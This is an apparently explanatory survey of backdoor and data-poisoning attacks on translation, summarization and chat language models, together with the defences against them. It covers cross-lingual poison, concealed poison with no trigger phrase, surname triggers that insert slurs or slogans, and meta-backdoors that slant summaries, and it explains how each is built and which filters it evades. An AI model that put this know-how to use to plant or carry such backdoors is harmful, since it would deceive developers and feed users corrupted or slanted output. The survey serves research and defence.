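The researchers made the poisoned pairs in three ways. Random insertion adds the trigger to a Malay sentence and the malicious word to its Javanese translation, with no regard for grammar. Replacement starts with a pair that already contains the trigger and changes only its translation. The third method puts poisoned Indonesian-English pairs into the Malay-Javanese file, imitating the mislabelling that is common in web data.

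They then applied two standard filters. Language identification checks that each sentence is in the right language, and LASER uses embeddings to compare the meanings of the two sentences in each pair. Each filter discarded the lowest-scoring 20% of the data, so a filter that couldn't tell poison from clean text would keep about 80% of the poison.

| Method | Success on Malay-Javanese | Success on Indonesian-English | Poison left after language identification | Poison left after LASER |
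|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | 17.7% | 13.8% | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Replacement | 39.8% | 13.3% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Mislabelled pairs | 27.4% | 19.9% | 50.7% | 100.0% |

The paper's headline success rate of about 20% is for mislabelled pairs, while the two stealthier methods succeeded 13% to 14% of the time. Mislabelled pairs are the easiest to catch, and language identification removed half of them. They also lowered BLEU on Malay-Javanese from 16.0 to 11.2, but a developer who checked only the average over all directions would have missed the drop, because the average stayed at 20.6.

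Data poisoned by the replacement method passed the filters more easily than clean data did. GPT-3.5 had written the sentences for this method, and they were tidier than the surrounding web text. LASER did worse than chance at detecting all three poisoning methods, and inserting random words even raised the similarity scores of some Malay-Javanese pairs.

The 1,024 poisoned pairs make up about 0.24% of the 430,000 Malay-Javanese pairs. The paper says the poison is less than 0.01% of the data for this low-resource language pair, but that figure fits only the whole corpus of 98.8 million pairs. Adding more poison raised the attack's success rate on Malay-Javanese but hardly changed it on Indonesian-English, where it stayed between 20% and 30% in a separate set of ten attacks.

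The choice of word made more difference. With 4,096 poisoned pairs, random insertion succeeded 32.0% of the time on Indonesian-English for nouns that Malay doesn't use, compared with 19.3% for nouns that Indonesian and Malay share. Clean Malay examples of the shared nouns probably counteracted the poison. The attack succeeded at most 3.0% of the time on numbers, since they are very common in training data and translators learn to copy them unchanged.

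Backdoors can cross languages more easily in chat models. *TuBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o on French or Chinese examples, 20% of which paired a trigger sentence with a refusal to answer, and then translated the trigger into the other test languages. Averaged over 12 languages, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. A French sentence and its Thai translation have almost no tokens in common, so the backdoor must have attached to the trigger's meaning. The six-language translator showed no sign of this. In tests on the open model BLOOM, only one of four defences worked well. It cut the average success of English refusals from 74.7% to 1.0%, but it needs a second model that the defender knows to be clean.

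Smaller chat models give mixed results. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found no clear transfer of the backdoor between languages in Llama-3.1-8B, and in Gemma-7B the transfer depended heavily on the amount of poisoned data.

### Poisoned examples without the trigger phrase

A search for "Einstein" or "tua" would still find the poisoned sentences in these attacks. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent this in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* by looking for training examples that don't contain the trigger phrase but change the model's weights in much the same way as examples that do.

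This is an optimization problem with two levels. The attacker wants to find the poisoned set D_poison that minimizes

L_adv(D_adv; argmin_θ L_train(D_clean ∪ D_poison; θ))

The inner part, starting at "argmin", is the victim's training, which finds the weights θ with the lowest ordinary loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The outer part is the attacker's goal. D_adv is a set of sentences with the desired mistranslation, and L_adv is low when the trained model gives that mistranslation a high probability.

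Solving this exactly would mean retraining the victim's model after every change to the poison. Wallace and colleagues instead simulate a single training step and calculate how each token in a poisoned example affects the attacker's loss after that step. This gives a score for every possible replacement token. Starting from an ordinary poisoned example, they try the 50 most promising candidates at each position, keep the best one and repeat until none of the forbidden tokens remain.

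The attack aimed to make a model translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". The model was a Transformer trained on 160,239 German-English pairs and tested on 36 sentences. Ordinary poison that contained both phrases succeeded every time with more than 30 examples. Concealed poison began to work with more than 50 examples and succeeded over 40% of the time with 150, or about 0.09% of the training data. With 36 test sentences, 40% is only about 15 mistranslations, so the true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

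The concealment was also incomplete. Translation was harder to attack than the other tasks, so Wallace and colleagues removed only "iced" and "hot" from the poisoned examples and allowed "coffee" to stay. A search for "coffee" could therefore find these examples, although a search for the full phrase would not.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights. Wallace and colleagues calculated the scores on several stand-in models, trained from different random starting points, and tested the poison on newly trained models. However, the stand-ins had the victim's architecture and were trained on the same kind of data. They argue that an attacker can usually guess the architecture, since most translators are Transformers, but they did not test whether the poison works on a different architecture.

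Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, applied a similar idea to the pre-training of language models. They searched for texts that would push the weights in the same direction as training on a secret prompt and response, which appeared nowhere in the data. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough for models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Their method also requires the victim's architecture and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Their target was easier, since they only checked whether the secret tokens were among the model's 20 most probable choices. That is enough for their aim, which was to let the owner of a dataset detect who had trained on it.

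### Looking for poison that doesn't mention its target

Wallace and colleagues proposed three defences but tested them only on sentiment classifiers, which label film reviews as positive or negative. One was to stop training early, because the classifier's accuracy levelled off while the attack was still gaining strength. They measured this on poisoned examples that did contain the trigger. A developer who doesn't know about the attack also can't tell how early to stop, and stopping too soon lowers accuracy.

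The other two rank the training examples for a person to inspect. Concealed examples often read badly, so one method puts those with the highest perplexity under GPT-2 first, though many unpoisoned film reviews are also written in odd English. An inspector who read the first 622 of 6,970 examples would have found 18 of the 50 poisoned ones, compared with four or five by reading the same number at random. The ranking helps, but most of the poisoned examples would remain.

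The third method ranks examples by how close their embeddings are to those of misclassified test sentences that contain the trigger. It found 42 of the 50 after 1,555 examples, but the developer must already know the trigger and have seen the attack succeed.

Translators might be easier to protect, because the concealed German sentences contain made-up compound words that a web miner could well reject, though Wallace and colleagues didn't run their pairs through one.

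### What each attacker has to know

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Checks that fail | Checks that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra word in English text | For smuggling, a good public translator | Filters on collected sentence pairs | Alignment and fluency checks after back-translation |
| Poison in another language pair | A word that both source languages can share, and a way into the smaller pair's data | Inspection of the attacked pair, LASER, average BLEU | Language identification, for mislabelled pairs only |
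| Examples without the trigger phrase | The architecture and similar training data | Searches for the trigger phrase | Perplexity ranking, with a lot of reading |

Smuggling is the most practical of these attacks because it requires the least knowledge and worked on a corpus of millions of pairs. A developer can counter it by running the filter after back-translation, not only on the collected pairs, because the collected pairs don't contain the false translation.

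The multilingual attack is harder to detect because developers often know little about the smaller languages and have few tools for checking text in them. The malicious words in these experiments were English, though, so a program could look for English words that keep turning up in Javanese sentences opposite the same Malay word. Nobody has tested this, and ordinary borrowed words would cause false alarms.

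Concealed poison requires the most knowledge of the victim's model, but it would also be the hardest to clean up. A developer who noticed "hot coffee" in the output could search the training data for the phrase, find nothing and not know which examples to delete. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend keeping records of where training data came from. With these records, the developer could leave out one source at a time and retrain until the mistranslation disappeared, though each attempt would be expensive for a large model.

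## Backdoors that force a fixed output, and a defence that generates backwards

The attacks on "help refugees" and "Albert Einstein" corrupted one phrase and left the rest of the sentence alone. A backdoor can also make a model write something that has little to do with its input. Chen and colleagues used a surname as the trigger and got translation and summarization models to insert a slur, stop in mid-sentence or output a whole prepared sentence. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) had already made an English-French translation model output a fixed phrase with a single pass of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tried more kinds of output and measured how little poisoned data each one needs.

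### A surname that produces a slur

Many earlier backdoors used nonsense strings such as "cf", which stand out in a sentence. Chen and colleagues instead replace "him" or "her" in a sentence with the name "Brunson", a method they call name substitution. "I want to ask him to reconsider" becomes "I want to ask Brunson to reconsider", which is still good English. In the German translation, they replace the word for "him" with a slur.

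Their English-German data had 4.5 million sentence pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.02% means about 900 poisoned pairs. They measured success on 91 standard test sentences, in which they replaced the pronoun with "Brunson", and on 1,000 real tweets that already contained the name.

| Poisoning rate | Trained from scratch, test sentences | Trained from scratch, tweets | Pre-trained, test sentences | Pre-trained, tweets |
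|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 90.3% | 88.3% | 31.3% | 17.3% |
| 0.1% | 92.5% | 93.5% | 68.3% | 45.0% |
| 0.2% | 96.7% | 93.8% | 76.5% | 84.7% |

BLEU stayed within 0.1 points of the clean model's 28.0 throughout.

The tweets are the better test. The rise from 90.3% to 92.5% is only two of the 91 sentences. The name also appears in any position and grammatical role in the tweets, but was only an object in the poisoned pairs. The attack was much less successful on the tweets with an older convolutional translator. At the lowest poisoning rate, it succeeded on 82.6% of the test sentences but only 54.7% of the tweets. That translator's BLEU score was also about four points lower, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that better translators are easier to poison.

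The pre-trained model looks far more resistant, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it for 30,000 updates, a tenth of the number they used from scratch. It was therefore trained on each poisoned pair about a tenth as often. They attribute the result to the short training, noting that neither the name nor the slur had appeared in pre-training. The difference in repetition may also explain why their result seems to contradict that of Xu and colleagues, who needed only 32 poisoned pairs to attack a pre-trained translator. Xu and colleagues used a small fine-tuning set, so those pairs could be repeated many times during training.

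Wang and colleagues made a more even comparison in their study of Malay-Javanese poison. They trained one translator from scratch and fine-tuned another from a pre-trained model, each with two passes over the same data. The attack's success rate on Indonesian-English differed by at most three percentage points between the two, so pre-training by itself seems to give little protection.

For summarization, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BART on 287,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They chose articles whose summaries mentioned the same person, so that the slur had an obvious place in the summary. The larger of two BART models produced the slur for 61.2% of triggered articles at a poisoning rate of 0.02%, or about 57 articles, and for 90.3% at 0.2%. At the higher rate, ROUGE-1 fell from 42.95 to 42.82, a drop too small for the model's owner to notice.

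A slur is easy to block with a word list applied to the finished text, but an attacker would get past the list by choosing an ordinary word. "Brunson" was also a convenient trigger, because a common name would face the same collisions that made "immigrant" and "earth" harder to attack.

### Stopping early, or saying something else entirely

Chen and colleagues also made the "end of text" token the target word, so that the translation would stop where the name should appear. They counted an attack as successful only if the output stopped at the same position as the name in the input.

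| Position of the name | Exact stops, test sentences | Exact stops, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 0% | 0% |
| Second word | 56.7% | 88.2% |
| Third word | 53.3% | 73.7% |
| Fourth word | 41.3% | 53.2% |

The measure is strict because German word order differs from English, so a translation can break off early without stopping at the matching word. When the name was the second word of a tweet, inputs of about 16 words produced outputs averaging three words. When it was the second word of an article, the average summary shrank from 55 words to 12.

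When the name came first, the attack failed completely on tweets, and the translations were about as long as the originals. This is probably because the name always replaced an object pronoun in the poisoned examples. Object pronouns rarely start an English sentence, so the model saw almost no examples with an empty output.

Replacing the whole output was harder. Chen and colleagues first used a fascist slogan in German as the target output for ordinary sentences containing the name, but the model hardly ever produced the slogan. When the input was very short, it instead produced a sentence saying that the vote would take place the next day at noon. That sentence probably came from the European Parliament records common in translation data.

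They then shortened the poisoned inputs to just the name and one random word, such as "Go Brunson". At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, this version produced the slogan 99.5% of the time when the name opened the test sentence, 28.5% when it was the last word, and 53.3% on tweets. Poisoning with the name alone produced it only 7.0% of the time on tweets, and repeating the name two to four times barely worked in any of the tests.

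The other words in a long sentence presumably interfere, since the model still has to translate each of them. In several published examples, the model wrote the slogan and then translated the rest of the tweet, which Chen and colleagues counted as a success. A user who saw this output would know something was wrong, so this backdoor is a poor choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. For summaries, Chen and colleagues used a more believable sentence, in which the model declined to summarize the text.

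### One word-piece, many triggers

Translation models usually get their word-pieces from byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging characters and pieces that often occur together. In Chen and colleagues' model, "Brunson" becomes "Brun" and "son", while "Watson" becomes "Wat" and "son". If several poisoned names share the ending "son", the model may link the slur to that piece. Other words with that ending could then set off the backdoor, even if they never appeared in the poisoned data.

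Chen and colleagues looked for such words by attaching every available prefix to "son" and putting each resulting word into a sentence about inviting someone to a party.

| Poisoned names | Examples per name | New triggers found | Average success over all triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunson | 1,000 | 0 | 90.3% |
| Brunson, Watson | 1,000 | 0 | 91.6% |
| Brunson, Watson, Jackson | 1,000 | 12 | 83.2% |
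| Brunson, Watson, Jackson | 2,000 | 51 | 81.8% |
| Brunson, Watson, Jackson | 3,000 | 58 | 79.9% |

The variety of names mattered more than the number of examples. Even 10,000 examples of "Brunson" created no new triggers, because the model could fit them all by learning that one name. With three names, the names' shared ending became the simplest thing the examples had in common.

The method makes the backdoor harder to defend against, because a defender could block all three names and still leave dozens of working triggers. It is less useful for getting honest users to set off the backdoor, because few of the published examples are words that anyone would type. "Boson" is one, but others include "cyson", "mherson" and "congratulson". An accomplice could type these, but could just as easily type "Brunson".

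The ending also shares a token with the ordinary word "son". Chen and colleagues don't report how the poisoned model translates that word. The many correct translations of "son" in the training data probably keep the backdoor from affecting it, and BLEU fell by only 0.09 points in the largest attack.

All of these attacks leave a false translation in the training data. Chen and colleagues tried to hide the link between the name and the slur by splitting the poison into two sets of sentence pairs. In one set, they changed "him" to "Brunson" in the English and left the German alone. In the other, they left "him" in the English and put the slur in the German. They hoped the model would connect the name with the slur, but it learned the two sets separately, translating "Brunson" as "him" and "him" as the slur.

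### ONION: deleting the word that doesn't fit

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed a defence that filters the input before it reaches the model. It deletes each word in turn, measures how much the sentence's perplexity under GPT-2 falls, and permanently removes any word whose deletion lowers perplexity by more than a set threshold. A stray "cf" makes a sentence much less predictable, so it is usually removed.

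ONION lowered attack success on text classifiers by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean inputs by about one point. The defence depends on finding the trigger. In one test on film reviews, the attack always succeeded when ONION missed the trigger word, but only 18% of the time when ONION removed it. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles with triggers that don't insert an odd word, such as a grammatical structure or a choice of synonyms.

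A name in place of a pronoun is that kind of trigger. When Chen and colleagues ran ONION on their own attacks, it identified the name no more than six times in any test. They report recall of 0% to 3.9%, but the exact rate is uncertain because the totals behind those percentages change with the threshold, and the totals for recall should stay fixed. Newer attacks on large language models also get past ONION. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), two of the attacks still succeeded at least 98% of the time on a news-classification task after ONION cleaned the inputs.

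ONION also suits classifiers better than translation models. It removed an average of 0.63 ordinary words per sentence from clean film reviews. Removing a word usually doesn't change whether a review is positive or negative, but it makes a translation of the sentence incomplete.

### Comparing outputs

ONION checks only the input. Sun and colleagues also use the output, reasoning that a small change to a sentence should not completely change its translation. Their first method deletes a word or paraphrases the input, runs the model again and compares the meanings of the two outputs. If deleting "cf" changes the output from an insult to an ordinary German sentence, "cf" was probably a trigger.

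This works for translation but is unreliable in dialogue, where several replies can be valid. Sun and colleagues trained a chatbot on film subtitles, and it answered "David" to "what 's your name?" but "John" to "what is your name?". Both replies are reasonable, but their meanings differ, so the comparison would treat a harmless question as poisoned.

When the attacker's trigger was an inserted nonsense word, the word-deletion test wrongly flagged 2% of clean inputs on a small translation task and 21% in dialogue. With paraphrasing, the figures were 4% and 18%.

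### Asking how likely the question is, given the answer

As a defence, Sun and colleagues train a second model on clean data with inputs and outputs swapped, so that it estimates the probability of an input given an output. Different answers such as "David" and "John" both make it likely that someone asked for a name, but an insult does not.

Let x be the input and y the model's output, and let x′ be a slightly changed input and y′ the output for that. The suspicion score is

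Score(x) = |log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′)| / (number of tokens in x)

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long inputs from getting high scores merely because they are long.

For example, suppose the reverse model gives the question about a name a log probability of about −6 when the output is a name, but −18 when it is an insult. Suppose also that the token "cf", because it is rare, has a log probability of −12 whatever the output is.

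| Input and output | Changed input and output | log p before | log p after | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "what 's your name ?", David | "what is your name ?", John | −6.5 | −6 | 5 | 0.1 |
| "cf what is your name ?", an insult | "what is your name ?", John | −30 | −6 | 6 | 4.0 |
| "cf what is your name ?", John | "what is your name ?", John | −18 | −6 | 6 | 2.0 |

The first row is the pair of questions that misled the earlier method, and its score is now close to zero. The second row is a working backdoor. In the third row, a clean model ignores a meaningless "cf", but the score is still 2.0 because deleting any rare token makes the input more likely. Half of the backdoor's score in this example therefore comes from the trigger being unusual, which ONION would also detect. The other half comes from the bad output, and only that half helps detect the backdoor when the trigger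 looks normal.

### How well it worked

Sun and colleagues tested four kinds of attack. The first inserts a nonsense word as the trigger, the syntactic attack uses a sentence structure, and the synonym attack uses particular word choices. The "triggerless" attack adds no trigger and relies on ordinary-looking training sentences that resemble the ones the attacker wants to affect. On translation, all four attacks had the same four-token malicious output as their target.

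These results are for IWSLT-14, an English-German task with 153,000 clean training pairs. A false alarm is a clean input that the defence flags as poisoned.

| Attack | Backward score: detected | Backward score: false alarms | ONION: detected | ONION: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 98% | 1% | 95% | 4% |
| Syntactic | 93% | 4% | 58% | 47% |
| Synonym | 94% | 4% | 53% | 42% |
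| Triggerless | 88% | 12% | 52% | 48% |

ONION detects inserted words nearly as well as the backward score and doesn't need a reverse model. Against the other attacks, it is little better than chance. On those three attacks, its false alarms also lowered translation quality, with BLEU against the correct translations between 13.0 and 15.5, compared with 26.4 to 28.0 for the backward score.

The simpler comparison of outputs performed better than ONION on translation. With paraphrasing, it detected 92% of syntactic attacks with 6% false alarms, almost as good as the backward score. It did much worse than the backward score on synonyms, with 71% detected and 24% false alarms. On a larger translation task with 3.9 million clean pairs, the backward score detected between 90% and 98% of the attacks.

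In dialogue, the defence detected 97% of inserted words with 2% false alarms, so having several valid replies was largely no longer a problem. The figures were 93% and 5% for synonyms, and 86% and 17% for the triggerless attack. The printed detection rate for the syntactic attack, 3%, is probably a misprint, because the defence reduced the overlap with the attacker's replies about as much as for the synonym attack.

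Even a 4% false-alarm rate is high if triggers are rare. If one input in 10,000 contained the synonym trigger, then among a million inputs the defence would catch 94 of the 100 poisoned ones and flag about 40,000 clean ones. That may be acceptable when a program edits the flagged inputs automatically, since the BLEU scores suggest that most of the edits did little harm, but the flags would be useless to a human investigator deciding which inputs to examine.

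### What the defence needs, and what the tests leave out

Sun and colleagues say that their methods don't rely on auxiliary models, but the backward score needs a reverse model, which has to be trained on clean data. A developer with 3.9 million trustworthy sentence pairs could train a clean translator on them and discard the suspect one. The defence makes more sense for someone who has downloaded a strong model and has only a little trusted data. Sun and colleagues trained their reverse models on the benchmark's clean data and did not test how much detection suffers when there is less of it. For a language pair such as Malay-Javanese, even a small trusted set may be hard to find.

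The attacks in the detection tests also poisoned an unusually large share of the training data, a third, whereas Chen and colleagues poisoned at most one example in 500. The inserted-word attack on IWSLT-14 needed far less than a third, scoring 90 BLEU against the attacker's sentence with one poisoned pair per hundred clean ones. In dialogue, the heavy poisoning cut BLEU on clean inputs by about a third, from 1.86 to 1.25, which the model's owner might well notice.

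A lower poisoning rate might not make detection much harder, because the defence examines the finished model's outputs. If a triggered model still outputs the same unrelated sentence, the score should be just as high. The choice of output is probably a bigger weakness of the test, because a fixed four-token sentence contains no information about the input and the reverse model has very little chance of reconstructing the input from it.

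Chen and colleagues' slur should be harder to detect. Most of the German sentence is still correct, and only "Brunson" has no counterpart in it. If that word has a log probability of −10, deleting it from a 25-token sentence changes the score by only 10/25, or 0.4, well below the change for the harmless "cf" in the example above. A score based on the least likely token would avoid this dilution, but neither group tested the backward score on name substitution. A slanted output that still reports the content faithfully may escape detection altogether, because the input remains likely given the output.

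The score also assumes that the small change disables the trigger. If an input contains the trigger twice and only one copy is deleted, the other still produces the same malicious output, so the two probabilities hardly differ. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a chat backdoor that depends only on how many turns the conversation has had, so deleting or paraphrasing words in the user's message would not disable it.

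Setting the threshold is also difficult. Sun and colleagues tuned the threshold for their output comparison on a validation set that is half poisoned, and presumably did the same for the backward score, but a real defender would have only clean examples.

Finally, the method is slow. To test each word of a 25-word sentence by deletion, the program has to produce 26 translations and score each one with the reverse model.

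### Later defences

Researchers working on translation next tried cleaning the training data instead of the input. Wang and colleagues, who built the fluency filter tested on "help refugees", objected that removing words from a user's sentence can make the translation incomplete or incoherent. However, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) found that defenders had paid little attention to filtering poisoned examples from the training data of text generators.

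Wang and colleagues also tried their filter on nonsense-word triggers like those in Sun and colleagues' tests. On German-English, average attack success fell from 89.0% to zero when the attack added a long phrase, but only from 46.2% to 27.7% when it added a single word. On Czech-English, the filter worked better against single words, cutting average success from 91.2% to zero, than against long phrases, where it fell from 55.8% to 36.8%. The 36.8% average covers five triggers whose results varied widely, so the filter probably stopped some of them completely and missed others.

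Chat inputs are longer, and an attacker can spread a trigger over several messages. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, fine-tuned chat models to refuse a request only after two separate user messages had each contained part of the trigger. With 5% of the conversations poisoned, the attack on the open model Mistral-7B succeeded 99.1% of the time with nonsense tokens and 97.6% with the names "John" and "Jeff" in front of the messages. ONION cut these figures to 1.7% and 54.6%. Chen and colleagues also found that it works less well against names. Using ONION to clean the training data would have taken about six times as long as the fine-tuning.

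A Transformer processes text in a series of layers, and a program can read a provisional next-token prediction from each one. Tong and colleagues suspected that a backdoor changes this prediction abruptly in the last few layers, so their own defence subtracts an earlier layer's log probabilities from the final layer's. This penalizes tokens that the earlier layer already favoured. The correction weakens as the reply gets longer, because the first few tokens largely decide whether the model refuses.

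On the same Mistral model, this defence cut the attack success rate to 14.4% for nonsense tokens and 12.5% for names, which is worse than ONION on nonsense tokens but much better on names. It needs no second model or clean data. However, it slightly lowered the quality of ordinary replies, and around 30% of attacks with either kind of trigger still worked when 20% of the conversations were poisoned.

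*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also uses a second model, but to check the output as the first model generates it. For each token, it divides the suspect model's probability by the reference model's. If the ratio is 20 or more, it discards the token and uses the reference model to choose another. A token with probability 0.8 in the suspect model and 0.01 in the reference model has a ratio of 80, so CleanGen would replace it.

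CleanGen cut the attack success rate from 65% to 2% against a chat backdoor spread over several turns. Helpfulness scores barely changed, and generation took about 1.3 times as long on average over five attacks. The method doesn't have to find or disable the trigger, so in principle it could also work against a trigger based on the number of turns.

The reference model can be weaker than the suspect one, which makes it easier to obtain than Sun and colleagues' reverse model. Li and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples. The reference model can also contain a backdoor, as long as the suspect model's attacker didn't plant it. That may be hard to check. The two models need the same tokenizer, so a defender will often pick a reference model from the same family as the suspect one, and both may have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

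## Meta-backdoors: how a model is trained to slant its output

In *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) described a backdoor that influences which of several acceptable outputs a model produces. This avoids obvious signs of an attack, such as a slur in place of a name or a slogan in place of a translation, which anyone could spot by comparing the output with the input. Their main example is a news summarizer that writes positive summaries of articles that mention a certain name and ordinary summaries of other articles. They call the attack model spinning, after the public-relations term, and the planted behaviour a meta-backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov published a fuller version, covering more tasks and kinds of slant, at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

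### A test that the output must pass

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), defines a backdoor in general terms as a second task alongside the main one, in which the model gives the attacker's output y\* on triggered inputs. In one example, a classifier labels every film review containing a certain name as positive. The two tasks conflict by definition on triggered inputs, because a negative review containing the name can't get both the correct label and the attacker's.

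A meta-backdoor replaces the fixed output y\* with a test:

t_meta : Y → {0, 1}

Here Y is the set of all possible outputs, and the test returns 1 if an output has the property the attacker wants. A conventional backdoor is the simple case in which the test only checks for the attacker's chosen label or phrase. For a property such as positive sentiment, the test is a machine-learning model.

The attacker needs an output that is valid for the input and also passes the test. Single-label classification rules this out because only one label is valid for each input. A longer output doesn't help if only one sequence is correct, as in part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on.

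Summaries leave a model more room to slant its output. One BBC article in the 2022 experiments reported that a lion had escaped from a South African park, and mentioned that a lion elsewhere had killed a tourist the week before. The original model's summary said that a three-year-old lion had escaped. A model spun towards negative sentiment added that a lion had mauled a woman a week earlier, a true detail from the article. A model spun towards positive sentiment called the escaped lion "badass", an opinion with no basis in the article. The positive summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 48.5, slightly above the original summary's 47.6.

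The main task and the meta-task sometimes conflict. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that some articles are too negative for any summary to be both coherent and positive. They also require a slanted output only to be plausible, not true, so a summary counts as "valid" if it is good enough for ROUGE and for a casual reader. In one example from the preprint, the spun model summarized an article about a takeover and wrote that the price was undisclosed. When the same article contained the trigger, the model gave a price of £1.5 billion and added a plan to raise sales by 20%, so at least one of the summaries was wrong.

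### Nobody has written the slanted examples

Xu and colleagues could make a poisoned translation by changing one word of a correct one, but flattering summaries are harder to produce in bulk. To teach a summarizer by example to flatter a new politician, an attacker needs many articles that mention the politician, each with a summary that is both flattering and faithful to the article. A large body of suitable text may exist for a well-known cause, but none exists for a new product or an unknown candidate. Writing the summaries by hand takes a lot of work. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe automatic generation as circular, because a program that could write the summaries would already do what the attacker is trying to achieve.

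This argument is weaker now than it was in 2021, because an attacker can ask a large language model for slanted text. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the chat model Llama-2-7b on answers that GPT-4 had written under instructions to take a particular view of a topic. Another model rated the negativity of the chat model's answers from 0 to 1. Training for a negative slant raised the average from 0.13 to 0.37. When the slanted examples came from Llama itself, ordinary fine-tuning raised it only to 0.21, so the quality of the model that generates the examples seems to matter.

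Even GPT-4's examples hardly produced a positive slant, lowering negativity only from 0.13 to 0.11. The chat model's output on these topics was already so positive that it had little room to become more so. News summaries leave more room for a positive slant, since the sentiment classifier in the 2022 paper rated only 41.2% of the original summarizer's output as positive.

Model spinning avoids the problem because it needs only a classifier that recognizes the slant, not slanted text. Anyone can download a classifier for sentiment.

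### Choosing a word stops the gradient

A natural approach is to have the classifier grade the summarizer's output during training. A negative rating raises the loss, and training changes the summarizer's weights to lower it. This requires the gradient, which measures how much a very small change in each weight would change the loss.

Choosing specific words makes it hard to train the summarizer on the classifier's loss. Suppose the summarizer is describing the lion and gives "young" a probability of 0.6 and "hungry" 0.3. If a small change in the weights raises "hungry" to 0.31, greedy search still picks "young", and the classifier receives the same sentence as before. The loss doesn't change, so the gradient is zero. It stays zero until the two words tie, when the output suddenly switches. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes this as a general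 obstacle to training text generators. Beam search has the same problem because it also ends by choosing specific words.

One way around it is to let the model write whole texts, score each one, and make the words in high-scoring texts more likely. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* that this kind of learning tends to be very noisy. A single score for a 20-word summary gives little information about which words were responsible for it.

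Hu and colleagues had the harmless goal of generating short sentences with a chosen sentiment or tense. To do this, they gave the classifier the model's word probabilities instead of its output words. Model spinning uses the same method.

### Pseudo-words

Before it has probabilities, the model has a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_N into probabilities that add up to 1:

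pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

A sentiment classifier normally begins by looking up each word of its input in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov skip the choice of a word and take an average of all the rows, weighted by the summarizer's probabilities:

pseudo-word = p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + … + p_N W_N

W₁ is the classifier's embedding row for the first token, and so on. If the summarizer gives one token all the probability, the pseudo-word is that token's embedding. Otherwise it lies between the embeddings of several tokens. The classifier takes one pseudo-word for each position in the summary and outputs a probability that the text is positive. The meta-task loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

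Every step in this calculation is smooth, so the gradient can pass back through the classifier into the summarizer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this arrangement adversarial task stacking. They freeze the classifier's weights and update only the summarizer's. If both could change, training could lower the loss by making the classifier label everything positive.

A small example shows what the gradient does. Suppose the summarizer is choosing between three words, and the classifier's embedding of each word is a single number for its sentiment. The pseudo-word is then just the mean sentiment m:

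m = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.2

The slope of the mean sentiment m with respect to the logit of word i is pᵢ(vᵢ − m), where pᵢ is the word's probability and vᵢ is its sentiment. A step of size 2 towards a higher mean adds twice the corresponding slope to each logit.

| Word | Sentiment | Probability before | Slope | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| young | 0 | 0.60 | +0.12 | +0.24 | 0.71 |
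| hungry | −1 | 0.30 | −0.24 | −0.48 | 0.17 |
| magnificent | +1 | 0.10 | +0.12 | +0.24 | 0.12 |

The mean rises from −0.20 to about −0.05, mostly because "hungry" becomes less likely. The neutral word "young" gains far more probability than "magnificent" does. A model can therefore start to slant its output by omitting unflattering words, well before any praise appears.

The slope is also proportional to the word's current probability. A flattering word that makes no sense here, such as "delicious", might start at 0.0001, so its slope would be about a thousandth of the slope for "magnificent". The method therefore mostly shifts probability among words that already suit the article.

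Repeated steps eventually overcome this restraint. After five more steps of the same size, "magnificent" is the most likely word, with a probability of about 0.66. Nothing in the meta-task loss would stop the probability from rising further.

In real training, the classifier reads the whole sequence, its embeddings have many dimensions, and each update changes weights that affect every article rather than adjusting the logits for one word.

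### What the classifier reads is not text

The classifier was trained on real words, not on blends of words such as "young", "hungry" and "magnificent", and the 2018 tutorial notes that a classifier can easily tell such blends from real text. A summarizer might exploit this difference by keeping "young" as the most likely word and spreading the remaining probability over several words of praise. The classifier would then rate the blend as fairly positive, but the printed summary would still contain "young".

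Hu and colleagues reduced the problem by gradually lowering a setting called the temperature, which concentrates the probabilities on fewer words until the blend is close to a single real word. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the plain softmax, but they measure success on finished summaries made of real words, so a blend that misled the classifier only during training would not count.

The training program adds padding tokens to short summaries to make all summaries in a batch the same length, and the summarization loss ignores these tokens. If the classifier receives them, the summarizer can replace them with positive words and get a positive score without changing the summary. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore hide padding and other special tokens from the classifier.

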